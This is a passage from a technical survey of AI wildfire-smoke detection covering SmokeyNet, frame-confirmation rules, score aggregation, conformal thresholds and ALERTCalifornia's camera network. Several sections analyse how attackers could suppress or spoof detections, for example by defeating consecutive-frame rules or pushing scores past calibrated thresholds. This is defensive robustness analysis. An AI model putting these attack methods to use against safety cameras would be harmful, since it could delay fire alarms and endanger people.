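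A CNN called ResNet34 converts each of the 90 tiles into a list of numbers that describes the tile's content. Dewangan and colleagues started with weights from a network trained on images of everyday objects. The network processes each tile separately, so it has not yet compared the two images.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) then combines each tile with the tile in the same position one minute earlier. An LSTM processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory from one step to the next:

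new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content.

Training sets the weights that control the gates, whose values lie between 0 and 1. For example, if the old memory is 2.0, the new content is 0.8, the forget gate is 0.5 and the input gate is 1, the new memory is 0.5 × 2.0 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.8. Combining old memory with new content lets the output for a tile depend on how the tile has changed.

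Finally, a vision transformer compares the 45 combined tiles with one another. A pale smudge may look like smoke in one tile alone but like part of a cloud bank when seen with the neighbouring tiles. The transformer also produces a summary of the whole image, which three more layers convert into a smoke score. SmokeyNet reports smoke if the score is above 0.5.

The training loss covers both the image and its tiles:

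loss = image loss + sum over 45 tiles of (CNN loss + LSTM loss + transformer loss).

Each term is the usual classifier loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the score for the correct label. A tile counts as smoke if more than 250 of its pixels, about 0.5%, lie inside a hand-drawn outline of the plume. Clear tiles are about 40 times as common as smoke tiles, so a network could do well by calling every tile clear. To prevent this, Dewangan and colleagues multiply the loss for smoke tiles by 40. At a score of 0.5, the loss is then 27.7 for a smoke tile and 0.69 for a clear tile. They multiply the loss for whole images with smoke by 5.

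The tile losses train the network to locate the smoke, which a label for the whole image can't do. But they require outlines, and Dewangan and colleagues left out of the training data 727 smoke images that had neither an outline nor a box. In 280 of these the smoke was hard to see, usually because the fire had just begun or the smoke was dispersing, so the network trained on fewer examples of the faint early smoke that matters most.

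### How much the second frame helps

Dewangan and colleagues tested SmokeyNet with some of its parts removed and compared it with standard networks. All results are averages over five training runs.

| Model | Frames | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Minutes to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 1 | 79.40 | 81.62 | 76.58 | 2.81 |
| ResNet34 + LSTM | 2 | 79.35 | 82.00 | 76.74 | 2.64 |
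| ResNet34 + transformer | 1 | 82.53 | 88.58 | 75.19 | 2.95 |
| SmokeyNet (all three parts) | 2 | 83.49 | 89.84 | 76.45 | 3.12 |
| SmokeyNet | 3 | 83.62 | 90.85 | 76.11 | 2.94 |
| ResNet50 | 1 | 68.51 | 63.35 | 89.89 | 1.01 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 71.56 | 81.34 | 56.88 | 5.01 |

Most of SmokeyNet's advantage over plain ResNet34 comes from comparing tiles within one image. The transformer, which makes this comparison, raises accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, and the previous frame adds another 1.0. Without the transformer, the previous frame makes almost no difference. A third frame adds 0.1 points but increases processing time from 52 to 80 milliseconds.

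Calculating movement explicitly helped slightly more. The team gave a version with a smaller CNN an extra input from a standard program that separates moving areas from a fixed background. Accuracy rose from 81.8% to 83.1%, and recall from 74.3% to 77.4%.

Time to detection is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. ResNet50 was fastest, at about one minute, but its precision and recall imply that it reported smoke in more than half of the smoke-free images. SmokeyNet's figures imply a false alarm rate of about 9%. At one image a minute, that would be about 65 false detections per camera in 12 hours of daylight, if the test images were typical. Low clouds caused many of these errors, and Dewangan and colleagues estimate that precision would rise from 89.8% to 94.8% without the clouds.

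SmokeyNet was also compared with three lab members experienced in spotting wildfire smoke. Each person judged one random image from each of the 62 test fires and could see the preceding image. Their average accuracy was 78.5%, with a precision of 93.5% and a recall of 74.4%. The task was difficult for both the people and the network because the expert who labelled the images had seen the later frames and knew where the smoke would appear.

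SmokeyNet's lead of five percentage points in accuracy is probably overstated. The human figures are consistent with each other only if about 70% of the 62 images contained smoke, compared with about half of the full test set. With that share of smoke images, SmokeyNet's accuracy would be about 81%, and its lead would be about two points, or one or two images out of 62.

Another experiment on FIgLib also found a small benefit from an earlier frame. In *AI4Fire*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested six general-purpose AI models that accept text and images, and gave them an earlier smoke-free picture from the same camera. In the first version of the test, the time between the two pictures differed between images with and without smoke, which revealed the answer. A simple program that measured how much the picture had changed was right 73% of the time. When the team used the same time gaps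 for both groups, the program's accuracy fell to 54%, close to chance. The AI models still found more smoke with the earlier picture, and their recall rose by 6.3 percentage points. The average of their accuracy on smoky and clear images rose by only 2.4 points, which implies slightly more false alarms.

### Following a suspicious area over time

Some systems use a single-frame detector to find suspicious areas and a second network to analyse how they change over time. Lostanlen, Isla and colleagues (2024) tested this design in *Scrapping The Web For Early Wildfire Detection* for Pyronear, a group that builds open-source tools for wildfire detection. They set the threshold of a small YOLOv8 detector to 0.01 so that it passed on even very weak detections. A CNN and an LSTM then analysed each area across a sequence of images to determine whether it contained smoke.

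Recall rose from 52.9% with YOLOv8 alone to 57.8% with the sequence model, while precision fell slightly, from 92.0% to 91.2%. The results on speed conflict. In the main comparison, the average time to detection fell from 1 minute 46 seconds to 1 minute 5 seconds. But in a separate list of 38 videos, it rose from 0.76 to 1.18 minutes, and the sequence model was later in 13 videos and earlier in only one. The evidence that sequences help find more smoke is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help find it sooner. A later version, *A Real-World Benchmark for Early Wildfire Detection Using Sequential Data* (Lostanlen, Isla and colleagues, 2026), again reports higher recall at similar precision, and that Pyronear's models run on Raspberry Pi computers in several countries.

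*Attention-Based Spatio-Temporal Approach for Fire and Smoke Detection*, a 2023 journal paper, describes a three-stage system. Rules for colour and movement select candidate areas, YOLOv5 searches them for fire and smoke, and a video transformer called TimeSformer checks each detection. TimeSformer uses 16 small frames, taken eight frames apart, which cover four to five seconds of ordinary video. In one example, YOLOv5 labelled a firefighter as fire and TimeSformer corrected the label.

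The results table appears to contain an error. With TimeSformer, accuracy rises from 0.92 to 0.95 for fire and from 0.75 to 0.85 for smoke, yet the total falls from 0.83 to 0.80. In the other rows the total is the average of the two classes, so 0.80 may be a misprint for 0.90. The improvement for smoke is also puzzling, because the paper attributes YOLOv5's errors on smoke to plumes it failed to detect, and a stage that only relabels existing detections can't recover those. The two rows may come from different test data or different detection thresholds.

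A network can also use the movement of smoke to locate flames that the smoke hides. In *Obscured Wildfire Flame Detection by Spatio-temporal Analysis of Smoke Patterns*, Meleti, Razi and Afghah (2026) trained a network on clips of 20 consecutive frames from drone footage of a planned burn in Arizona. They labelled the clips using pictures from an infrared camera beside the ordinary one, which showed where the fire was. After training, the network needed only the ordinary video.

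The network extracts features from each frame with a CNN and calculates how strongly each frame should influence the others. Because it compares whole frames, a 20-frame clip needs 20 × 20 = 400 comparisons. The standard alternative compares every position in every frame with every other, which takes 5,120 × 5,120, or about 26 million, comparisons for feature maps of 16 by 16 positions. In the team's best setting, comparing whole frames also located fires more accurately, with an F-measure of 92.5%, compared with 86.0% for the alternative.

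The network correctly classified 98% of the test clips as fire or no fire. However, all the clips came from seven pairs of long videos of one burn, so training and test clips may show nearly the same scene even though they share no frames. Meleti and colleagues also did not test a single-frame version, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from movement.

### Temporal confirmation

Temporal confirmation needs no special network. In the simplest version, the software counts consecutive frames that contain a detection and raises the alarm when the count reaches a set number. Example code for Pyronear's *yolo11s sensitive detector* requires five frames and uses a score threshold of 0.20.

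If the detector draws boxes, the software must also decide whether the boxes in two frames belong to the same object. It usually does this with IoU. If a new box overlaps enough with one from the previous frame, the software adds one to that object's count; otherwise it starts a new count. This works well at high frame rates, because a plume moves little between frames. But at one image a minute, a small plume may drift so far between images that its boxes no longer overlap.

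Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, tested temporal confirmation as part of a surveillance system. Each detection from a YOLOv10 network has to pass five filters:

1. The score must be at least 0.40 for fire or 0.55 for smoke.
2. The box must cover between 0.3% and 85% of the frame.
3. The colour must be plausible.
4. The detection must persist over several consecutive frames, matched by IoU.
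5. The same place must not have raised an alert very recently.

The team tested the system on 49 clips from FIRESENSE, a public collection of flame and smoke videos. Without the filters, a detection in any single frame counted as an alarm. This rule found all 24 fires but gave false alarms on 13 of the 25 clips without fire or smoke. With the filters, false alarms fell to 1 of 25, and the system found 23 of the 24 fires. In a separate test, the system reported a fire 1.9 seconds after it appeared.

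The unfiltered rule is bound to do badly on long clips. A detector with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm in each frame would give at least one in 95% of 300-frame clips. Dumitru and Spînu attribute most of the improvement to temporal confirmation, but they did not test it without the other filters. The sample is also small, so one false alarm in 25 clips is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 20%.

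The single-frame filters, used alone, reject many correct detections. On the still images of D-Fire, where temporal confirmation is impossible, they reduced false alarms from 19.4% to 8.9% but also cut detection from 89.7% to 53.6%. The colour filter caused 54% of the lost detections, and the size filter 22%. In a 1920 by 1080 pixel frame, the size filter rejects anything smaller than about 79 by 79 pixels. The small plume from *Nemo* is about 30 times too small to pass. In a video, a fire can fail the filters in many frames and still raise the alarm if it passes in enough consecutive ones. This explains how the system could lose detections in so many still images but lose only one FIRESENSE fire.

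### The arithmetic of a three-frame rule

Suppose a system raises an alarm only after three detections in a row. Sandireddy set YOLOv8n's threshold to miss about 5% of images with fire or smoke, and measured a false alarm rate of 0.023 on the others. If errors in consecutive frames were independent, the chance of three false detections in a row would be

0.023³ ≈ 0.000012.

At one frame per second, this reduces false alarms from about 2,000 a day to about one. The chance of detecting a real fire in three given frames also falls, from 0.95 for a single frame to

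0.95³ ≈ 0.857.

An attack that halves the detection rate has a much larger effect under this rule. If the chance of detection in each frame drops to 0.5, the chance of three detections in a row is 0.5³ = 0.125.

A fire lasts longer than three frames, though, so the system gets further chances. With a detection chance of *p* per frame, the average number of frames until the third detection in a row is

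(1 − *p*³) / ((1 − *p*) × *p*³).

The average wait is 3.3 frames when *p* = 0.95 and 14 frames when *p* = 0.5. An attack that reduces *p* from 0.95 to 0.5 therefore delays the alarm by about 11 seconds at one frame per second, which may not matter much, but by about 11 minutes at one frame per minute. If the attack reduces *p* to 0.1, the average wait is 1,110 frames, or more than 18 hours at one frame per minute. Without the rule, the average wait would be ten frames.

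Other rules involve different trade-offs. The table gives the chance that each rule is met in a single group of frames, if errors are independent.

| Rule | False alarm, 0.023 per frame | Detection, 0.95 per frame | Detection under attack, 0.5 per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 0.023 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Three in a row | 0.000012 | 0.857 | 0.125 |
| Any three of five | 0.00012 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
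| Five in a row | 0.000000006 | 0.774 | 0.031 |

Requiring detections in any three of five frames gives about ten times as many false alarms as requiring them in three consecutive frames, but it detects far more fires, especially under attack.

### Errors that persist

Errors in consecutive frames are rarely independent. A cloud that looks like smoke in one frame will probably look like smoke a second later. Sandireddy's detectors marked small spots near the horizon in hillside pictures, and those spots could remain in view for hours.

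The correct calculation multiplies the chance of the first error by the chance that it continues:

P(three errors) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two).

If a false detection has a 90% chance of recurring in the next frame, the chance of false detections in three consecutive frames is 0.023 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.019. That is about 1,500 times the figure for independent errors and only slightly lower than the rate for a single frame. Waiting longer helps only if the cause disappears in the meantime, as a glint does but a bank of fog may not.

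Dumitru and Spînu found the same limit in software that reads vehicle number plates. Combining the readings from several frames raised the number of plates read correctly from 22 to 27 out of 33. The software misread most of the remaining plates in almost every frame, and voting can't correct such errors. Nor can it correct a fire detector that misclassifies a lamp or cloud in nearly every frame.

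Temporal confirmation therefore stops a triggering attack that fools the detector for a single frame, but a spoofed input that stays in view passes as easily as a steady cloud does. The looped flame video in Chagger's laboratory tests, for example, could play for as long as any rule required.

A detector can also miss a real fire in every frame. SmokeyNet missed one test fire completely because the smoke rose directly behind a transmission tower. An obstruction placed there by an attacker would hide the smoke in the same way, and temporal confirmation would not help.

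Temporal confirmation makes a suppression attack easier when the attack works only some of the time. Without it, the attacker has to prevent detection in every frame, because a single detection raises the alarm. If confirmation requires three detections in a row, the attacker only has to prevent detection in every third frame, so the detector could find the fire in two-thirds of frames and never raise the alarm. With five in a row, that share rises to 80%. Raising the alarm after detections in any three of five frames removes this weakness, because the attacker would have to prevent at least three detections in every five frames.

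A network that uses movement could in principle reject a still picture of smoke because it doesn't grow. The first stage of the three-stage system with TimeSformer requires movement, so it should filter out a printed flame, but it would also filter out a real fire if the video froze. SmokeyNet may offer less protection against still pictures. It is almost as accurate with one frame as with two, which suggests it relies mainly on what smoke looks like.

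## How detector scores become an alarm

An object detector may return dozens of boxes for one image, each with its own confidence score, but a fire alarm either sounds or stays silent. The software therefore needs a rule that turns the boxes into one score for the image, and an alarm threshold for that score. Sandireddy compared three such rules on two public detectors. He also showed that a statistical method, split conformal prediction, can set the threshold so that the average miss rate stays below a chosen target. The method works only if new images resemble those used to set the threshold, so an attacker can defeat it by making new images differ.

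### Three ways to score an image

Sandireddy ran YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s over the 4,306 test images of D-Fire and kept up to 100 boxes per image, including very weak ones with scores down to 0.001. If the boxes have scores c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, from highest to lowest, the rules are:

- Highest score: s = c₁.
- Noisy-OR: s = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃), which combines the three highest scores.
- Highest score among boxes that are not tiny: s is the highest score of any box that covers at least 0.1% of the image.

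Suppose an image has three boxes with scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and the first covers only 0.05% of the image. The highest-score rule gives 0.40. Noisy-OR gives 1 − 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.73. The third rule excludes the first box because it is too small, and gives 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, only noisy-OR raises an alarm.

Noisy-OR treats the scores as independent probabilities when it calculates the chance that at least one box is real. The scores are not independent, because two boxes around the same plume can both survive non-maximum suppression and then count as separate evidence. *Enhanced fire detection* (2026) instead merges overlapping YOLO boxes with Dempster–Shafer theory, which combines evidence while allowing for conflict and doubt.

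The third rule discards tiny boxes on the assumption that they are mostly noise. In a 1920 by 1080 pixel image, it removes anything smaller than about 46 by 46 pixels. Like Dumitru and Spînu's size filter, it would remove the small plume from *Nemo*.

### One threshold, two miss rates

Developers often fix the threshold at 0.25 or 0.5. Sandireddy's results show how much the effect depends on the detector and the rule:

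| Detector | Rule | Missed at 0.25 | False alarms at 0.25 | Missed at 0.5 | False alarms at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | Highest score | 4.3% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| YOLOv8n | Noisy-OR | 2.8% | 3.2% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| YOLOv8n | No tiny boxes | 5.8% | 2.3% | 18.5% | 0.6% |
| YOLOv5s | Highest score | 2.3% | 2.9% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| YOLOv5s | Noisy-OR | 1.3% | 3.8% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| YOLOv5s | No tiny boxes | 4.1% | 2.5% | 9.9% | 0.7% |

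With the highest-score rule and a threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n misses 17.3% of images with fire or smoke, and YOLOv5s misses 8.4%. The two detectors are almost equally good at ranking images with fire above images without it, but YOLOv8n gives lower scores to many of the same kinds of image. A user needs labelled examples to discover this difference.

### Making the scores more trustworthy

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 80% of predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group the predictions by score, compare the accuracy of each group with its average score, and average the differences, weighted by group size:

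ECE = sum over groups of (share of predictions) × |accuracy − average score|.

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average score of 0.9, but only 48 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.8. The other 40 have an average score of 0.6, and 24 of them are right, so their accuracy is also 0.6. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the predictions, which is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

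In *Learning to Calibrate for Reliable Visual Fire Detection* (2025), Zhang, Zhou and Gong tried to reduce this error by adding a version of the ECE to the training loss of two fire classifiers. On DFAN, a set of pictures of burning vehicles, buildings and forests, the ECE fell from 0.054 to 0.040 and accuracy fell from 87.5% to 86.9%. The DFAN test set has only about 380 pictures, so the drop in ECE could be due to chance. On EdgeFireSmoke, a set of drone pictures, the ECE fell from 0.012 to 0.006 and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.8%.

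Accuracy changes in jumps, which gradient descent can't handle, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a smooth function of the score. As published, that function does not depend on whether the prediction was right, so it is unclear why it should correct overconfidence. When the team gave the new term its full weight from the start, the ECE on EdgeFireSmoke rose to 0.113, about nine times the original value.

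Calibrated scores are useful for weighing costs. Suppose one missed object is as bad as λ false alarms, and a box has probability *p* of being real. Dropping the box has an expected cost of λ*p* and keeping it costs 1 − *p*, so it is worth keeping if

*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + λ).

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, propose this rule for detecting road users. If a missed fire were as bad as 99 false alarms, the same rule would raise an alarm when the probability of fire reached 1%.

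Good calibration doesn't guarantee a low miss rate. If 1,000 images each score 0.3 and 300 of them contain fire, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.5 misses all 300.

Another approach corrects the score of each box after detection. Joshi, William and Joshi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Detection Framework for Enhanced Fire and Smoke Detection*, trained a small network to correct the score using five numbers: the original score, an estimate of its uncertainty, and measures of colour, edges and texture. They estimated the uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the detector and measuring how much the score varied between runs. On D-Fire, the precision of YOLOv8n rose from 0.712 to 0.845 and its recall from 0.674 to 0.82, while the time per image rose from 12.8 to 20.2 milliseconds. YOLOv5n improved by similar amounts.

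There are reasons for some caution about these gains. YOLOv8n's mAP@50 rose only from 0.625 to 0.651, while Soft-NMS, a simpler method that lowers the scores of overlapping boxes, reached 0.657. The reported AP for fire is 0.60, but a precision of 0.82 at a recall of 0.79 implies an AP of at least 0.65 under the usual definition. The role of uncertainty is also doubtful. In deployment, Joshi and colleagues run the detector only once to save time, so their formula for variation between runs always gives zero. Colour, edges and texture may therefore account for most of the improvement.

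*Reliable Smoke Detection via Optical Flow-Guided Feature Fusion and Transformer-Based Uncertainty Modeling* (2025) describes a smoke classifier that outputs, with each probability, a second number indicating how much to trust it. This number could help decide which images a person should check, but the system still needs a threshold.

### Setting the threshold from known fires

Split conformal prediction starts from the miss rate that the user will accept, α, and works back to a threshold. It needs *n* calibration images that contain fire or smoke and played no part in training. The software scores these images, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and calculates

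k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The threshold is the score in position *k*, and any image that scores at least as high raises an alarm. With 99 calibration images and a target of 5%, *k* = ⌊0.05 × 100⌋ = 5, so the fifth-lowest score becomes the threshold.

To see why this works, add one new fire image to the 99. If it comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The system misses the fire only if the new score is below the old fifth-lowest, which puts it in one of the bottom five places. The chance of that is at most 5/100. In general,

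P(miss) ≤ k / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The proof holds for any detector, so even a poor one meets the target, but it raises more false alarms. Stricter targets need more calibration images. With fewer than 19 images for a 5% target, or fewer than 99 for a 1% target, *k* is zero and the system has to raise an alarm on every image.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. A user who calibrates once, with 99 images and a 5% target, could easily get a true miss rate from about 2% to 10%. A larger calibration set narrows this range. A related method, the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm, chooses a lower position in the ranking so that the target holds with high probability, but it needs more data.

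### What a low miss rate costs

Sandireddy divided the D-Fire test images at random into two halves, set the threshold on one half and measured the errors on the other. He repeated this 200 times. The average miss rate met the target for both detectors, all three rules and targets of 10%, 5% and 1%. With the highest-score rule and a 5% target, the median threshold was 0.277 for YOLOv8n and 0.420 for YOLOv5s, so no single value would suit both. The false alarm rates were:

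| Detector | Rule | 10% miss target | 5% miss target | 1% miss target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | Highest score | 1.3% | 2.3% | 9.2% |
| YOLOv8n | Noisy-OR | 1.0% | 1.9% | 8.4% |
| YOLOv8n | No tiny boxes | 1.5% | 3.0% | 19.1% |
| YOLOv5s | Highest score | 0.8% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| YOLOv5s | Noisy-OR | 0.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| YOLOv5s | No tiny boxes | 0.8% | 1.9% | 21.9% |

Reducing the miss target from 5% to 1% raises the false alarm rate from 1.2–3.0% to 6.7–21.9%, mainly because the detectors find almost nothing in the hardest fire images. YOLOv8n produced no boxes in its four lowest-scoring fire images, even at a score of 0.001, so no useful threshold can recover them. Ignoring tiny boxes makes this worse, because some hard images contain only a small, distant fire.

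The guarantee also applies to the miss rate across all images with fire or smoke, so a low rate on easy images can offset a high rate on hard ones. With the highest-score rule and a 5% target, YOLOv8n missed 0.4% of images with both fire and smoke but 8.2% of those with smoke alone. YOLOv5s missed 0.8% and 8.6%, respectively. A user who needs early warning could set the threshold using smoke-only images, but the lower threshold would cause more false alarms.

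A detector can also adjust its threshold to each image. *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (2024) tests this on software that marks the fire pixels in an image. A second network learns which images are difficult and need a lower threshold. The target was to find 90% of fire pixels, and the method found 89.8% on average. Of the pixels it marked, 40.3% were fire, compared with 36.3% for a single threshold. But an attacker who changes the image may also be able to change the threshold.

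### From percentages to alarms per day

A false alarm rate of 2.3% sounds low until many cameras are running. The following example illustrates the arithmetic and describes no real network. If 1,200 cameras each send one image a minute, they produce

1,200 × 60 × 24 = 1,728,000 images a day.

Almost none of these show a fire, so a false alarm rate of 2.3% gives about 39,700 false alarms a day, or 33 per camera. With the 1% miss target, the same detector and rule would give about 159,000.

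Suppose the cameras also record ten fires that day, each visible in 30 images. A detector that finds fire in 95% of those images raises 285 correct alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real. Limiting false alarms to 100 a day would require a rate of only one in about 17,000 images. Large systems therefore add temporal confirmation, and often human review. Many D-Fire images without fire are deliberately confusing, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary views may be lower, but a week of fog could make it much higher.

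### When new images are different

The proof relies on exchangeability, the assumption that a new fire image is as likely as any calibration image to take any given place in the ranking. Random halves of one dataset satisfy this assumption by design, so Sandireddy's results are weak evidence of how the threshold would perform at a new site. A new site also rarely has fire images, so its operator would usually have to calibrate with images from elsewhere.

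Darkness alone can raise a detector's miss rate above the level its threshold was set for. Taylor and colleagues tested a detector of vehicles, pedestrians and other road users, with a threshold set to miss at most 20% of objects on clear days. At night it missed 28% to 36%. New thresholds for night-time brought the miss rate back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. These figures don't carry over to smoke and flame, because they come from road scenes and count missed objects, whereas misses by a fire alarm are counted per image. But darkness and fog also lower the contrast of smoke, so a threshold set on clear afternoons may be too high for either condition.

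An attacker breaks the assumption behind calibration by choosing changes that lower the score. A conformal image classifier, for example, returns a set of possible labels that should contain the right one in, say, 90% of cases. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025), very small pixel changes reduced that share to nearly zero. The same mathematics applies to a fire alarm, so a threshold calibrated to miss 5% of fires gives no protection against an attack that calibration didn't cover.

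### How far an attack must move the score

A suppression attack must push a fire image's score below the alarm threshold. A score of 0.80 must fall by 0.30 to reach a threshold of 0.5, and by 0.52 to reach the calibrated threshold of 0.277. A lower threshold makes fires harder to hide but false alarms easier to trigger. An image without fire that scores 0.05 must rise by 0.45 to reach 0.5, but by only 0.23 to reach 0.277.

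Sandireddy's figures show how many images are close to the threshold. Under the highest-score rule, YOLOv8n scores 4.3% of fire and smoke images below 0.25 and 17.3% below 0.5. If the threshold is 0.25, an attack that lowers every score by 0.25 would raise YOLOv8n's miss rate from 4.3% to 17.3% and YOLOv5s's from 2.3% to 8.4%. Sandireddy did not test any attacks, and a real one might lower scores by much more.

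The scoring rule also affects what an attacker needs. With noisy-OR and a threshold of 0.5, an attacker can trigger a false alarm without a high-scoring box. Three boxes that each score 0.21 are enough, because 1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.51.

How much the image must change depends on how sensitive the network is. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, use classifiers with a known limit, *L*, on how fast the score can change. An attack must then satisfy

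size of change ≥ (score − threshold) / L,

where the size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Suppose *L* = 1, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the gap is 0.52. A 640 by 640 pixel colour image has 1,228,800 values. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value needs to change by at least 0.52 / √1,228,800 ≈ 0.0005, or about an eighth of one brightness level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Even this limit, then, doesn't rule out an invisible attack. For ordinary networks *L* is usually unknown, and calculating it exactly is impractical.

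If an attack is known to lower a score by at most 0.1, lowering the threshold by 0.1 restores the guarantee but causes more false alarms. For a classifier, the same kind of protection means returning a longer list of possible labels. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, Massena and colleagues had to return 111 labels on average to protect against very small changes.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski protect ordinary networks by running them on many noisy copies of each image and counting how often the score passes a threshold. A small change to the image changes this count only slightly. Their method needs about 150 copies for small images, compared with thousands for earlier methods. Joshi and colleagues measured 12.8 milliseconds per run for YOLOv8n, so 150 runs would take about two seconds, which is fast enough for one image a minute but too slow for live video.

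Another option is to calibrate on images that have already been attacked. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, tried this with image classifiers and changes of up to 8 or 16 brightness levels per pixel. The guarantee held approximately when the real attack was about as strong as the one used for calibration. Against stronger attacks the classifier missed the right label too often, and against weaker ones it returned more labels than necessary. Their attack took a single gradient step, and a more thorough attack of the same size would probably do more damage. A fire alarm calibrated this way would always have a lower threshold, so it would give more false alarms even if no one ever attacked it.

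## Which systems are in use

The largest camera networks watch for wildfires across whole US states, and people check the alerts before sending fire crews. Operators publish how many fires the cameras detected, but these totals leave out missed fires. Little is public about their models, and many commercial systems for buildings are also closed. Open-source systems are usually smaller, but anyone can download their weights to measure their errors or prepare an attack.

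### ALERTCalifornia

The University of California San Diego runs ALERTCalifornia, a network of cameras mostly on high ground. Its AI alerts go to CAL FIRE, the state's fire agency. In *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion*, a summary of its work up to 2026, CAL FIRE counts more than 1,300 cameras with AI. These cameras have alerted the agency to 3,600 fires, more than half of them before anyone called 911.

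In *AI-powered camera in Corral Canyon strengthens wildfire detection*, Burke (2026) quotes the network's founder, Neal Driscoll, on how the cameras work. They can turn full circle about every two minutes, taking 12 frames each time, and they use near-infrared light at night. The system processes more than 7 million images a day. If 1,300 cameras swept continuously, they would produce 11.2 million, so some probably spend much of the day on other tasks, such as zooming in on a suspected fire.

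The clearest description of the model is in Caulfield's 2023 article for the chip maker Nvidia, *How AI Helps Fight Wildfires in California*. It reports that a Californian company called DigitalPath developed a CNN for the network and trained it on Nvidia chips, but does not specify the layers, input size or alarm threshold. Yee's *From Embers to Algorithms*, another Nvidia article, adds that DigitalPath uses several models together. ALERTCalifornia itself calls the tool anomaly detection and says it can tell smoke from other particles in the air.

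The current system may differ from the 2023 CNN. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab now works with the network, and Burke reports that a camera installed near Malibu in 2026 uses the lab's technology. Nobody quoted in these accounts says whether the CNN is still running.

#### From eight million images to a hundred alerts

In 2023 DigitalPath's software reduced about 8 million images a day to about 100 alerts, or one for every 80,000 images. In Sandireddy's tests, YOLOv8n had a false alarm rate of 2.3% at the threshold that missed 5% of fire and smoke images. At that rate, it would produce about 184,000 false detections from 8 million images. DigitalPath's CNN may have a much lower rate, but the software also reduces the number of alerts by merging views of the same event from different cameras. Caulfield does not separate the two effects, so one in 80,000 is not the CNN's false alarm rate.

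Most alerts are probably not new wildfires. If CAL FIRE's 3,600 fires date from the start of the AI trial in June 2023, that is about three fires a day, compared with roughly 100 alerts. The comparison is rough because the 2023 alert figure also covered cameras outside California, and some alerts may have shown planned burns. Still, staff may have to look at dozens of alerts for each wildfire.

Staff in CAL FIRE's 21 dispatch centres and in regional intelligence centres review the alerts. According to KESQ, a Californian television station, dust and passing clouds cause some of the false ones. CBS News describes a case in which a camera stopped its sweep and zoomed in on a suspicious spot. Scott Slumpff, a CAL FIRE battalion chief, confirmed that it was a fire and sent a crew, which held it to about 10 by 10 feet.

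These decisions also help to train the model. In the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI fight wildfires* (2023), Driscoll explains that the AI learns each time an official confirms that a detection is a fire. This should help with clouds and dust that keep causing alerts. The model can't learn from a fire it never flagged unless somebody later finds and labels the images. Mistaken confirmations would also enter the training data.

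#### Cameras and emergency calls

In 2025 the cameras detected 915 fires before anyone reported them, according to CAL FIRE's Phillip SeLegue in Connecticut Public's *AI is watching for wildfires across the drought-stricken West* (2026). Driscoll says the longest lead over the first 911 call was two and a half hours.

Camera alerts also often come after a 911 call. If slightly more than half of the 3,600 alerts came before a 911 call, then in well over a thousand cases the caller was first or neither was clearly first. A late alert can still help by showing dispatchers where the fire is and how fast it is growing. The 3,600 alerts include only fires that the AI found, so to calculate a miss rate, CAL FIRE would also have to count the fires that were visible to a camera but never caused an alert.

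### How many fires start within range

A camera can't detect a fire that is too far away or behind a ridge. In *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending*, Puech, de Moor and colleagues (2026) measured the distance from recorded California ignitions to the nearest of ALERTCalifornia's 699 camera sites. They counted a fire as detected if it started within a chosen distance of a site. This ignores hills, haze and AI errors, so their results are upper limits on detection for each distance.

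The last column below is a separate calculation of how wide a plume must be to span 12 pixels, the level that Çetin and colleagues apply to wildfire. It assumes that each of the 12 frames in a sweep covers 30 degrees and is 1,920 pixels wide:

width of 12 pixels = 12 × distance × (π / 6) / 1,920.

| Distance from a camera | 2024 ignitions within it | 2021–2023 ignitions, by year | Width of 12 pixels |
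|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 18.5% | 19.2–20.3% | 16 m |
| 10 km | 49.8% | 45.3–52.4% | 33 m |
| 20 km | 83.5% | 75.9–83.8% | 65 m |
| 32 km | 92.8% | 90.7–95.1% | 105 m |
| 50 km | 100% | 100% | 164 m |

The answer depends almost entirely on how far away a camera can detect smoke. Government Technology gives a range of 60 miles (97 km) on a clear day and 120 miles on a clear night. At 97 km, though, a plume would have to be more than 300 metres wide to span 12 pixels. A camera may be able to see a fire at that distance, but only after the fire has grown. For small fires, the 10 km and 20 km rows are probably more useful than the 50 km row.

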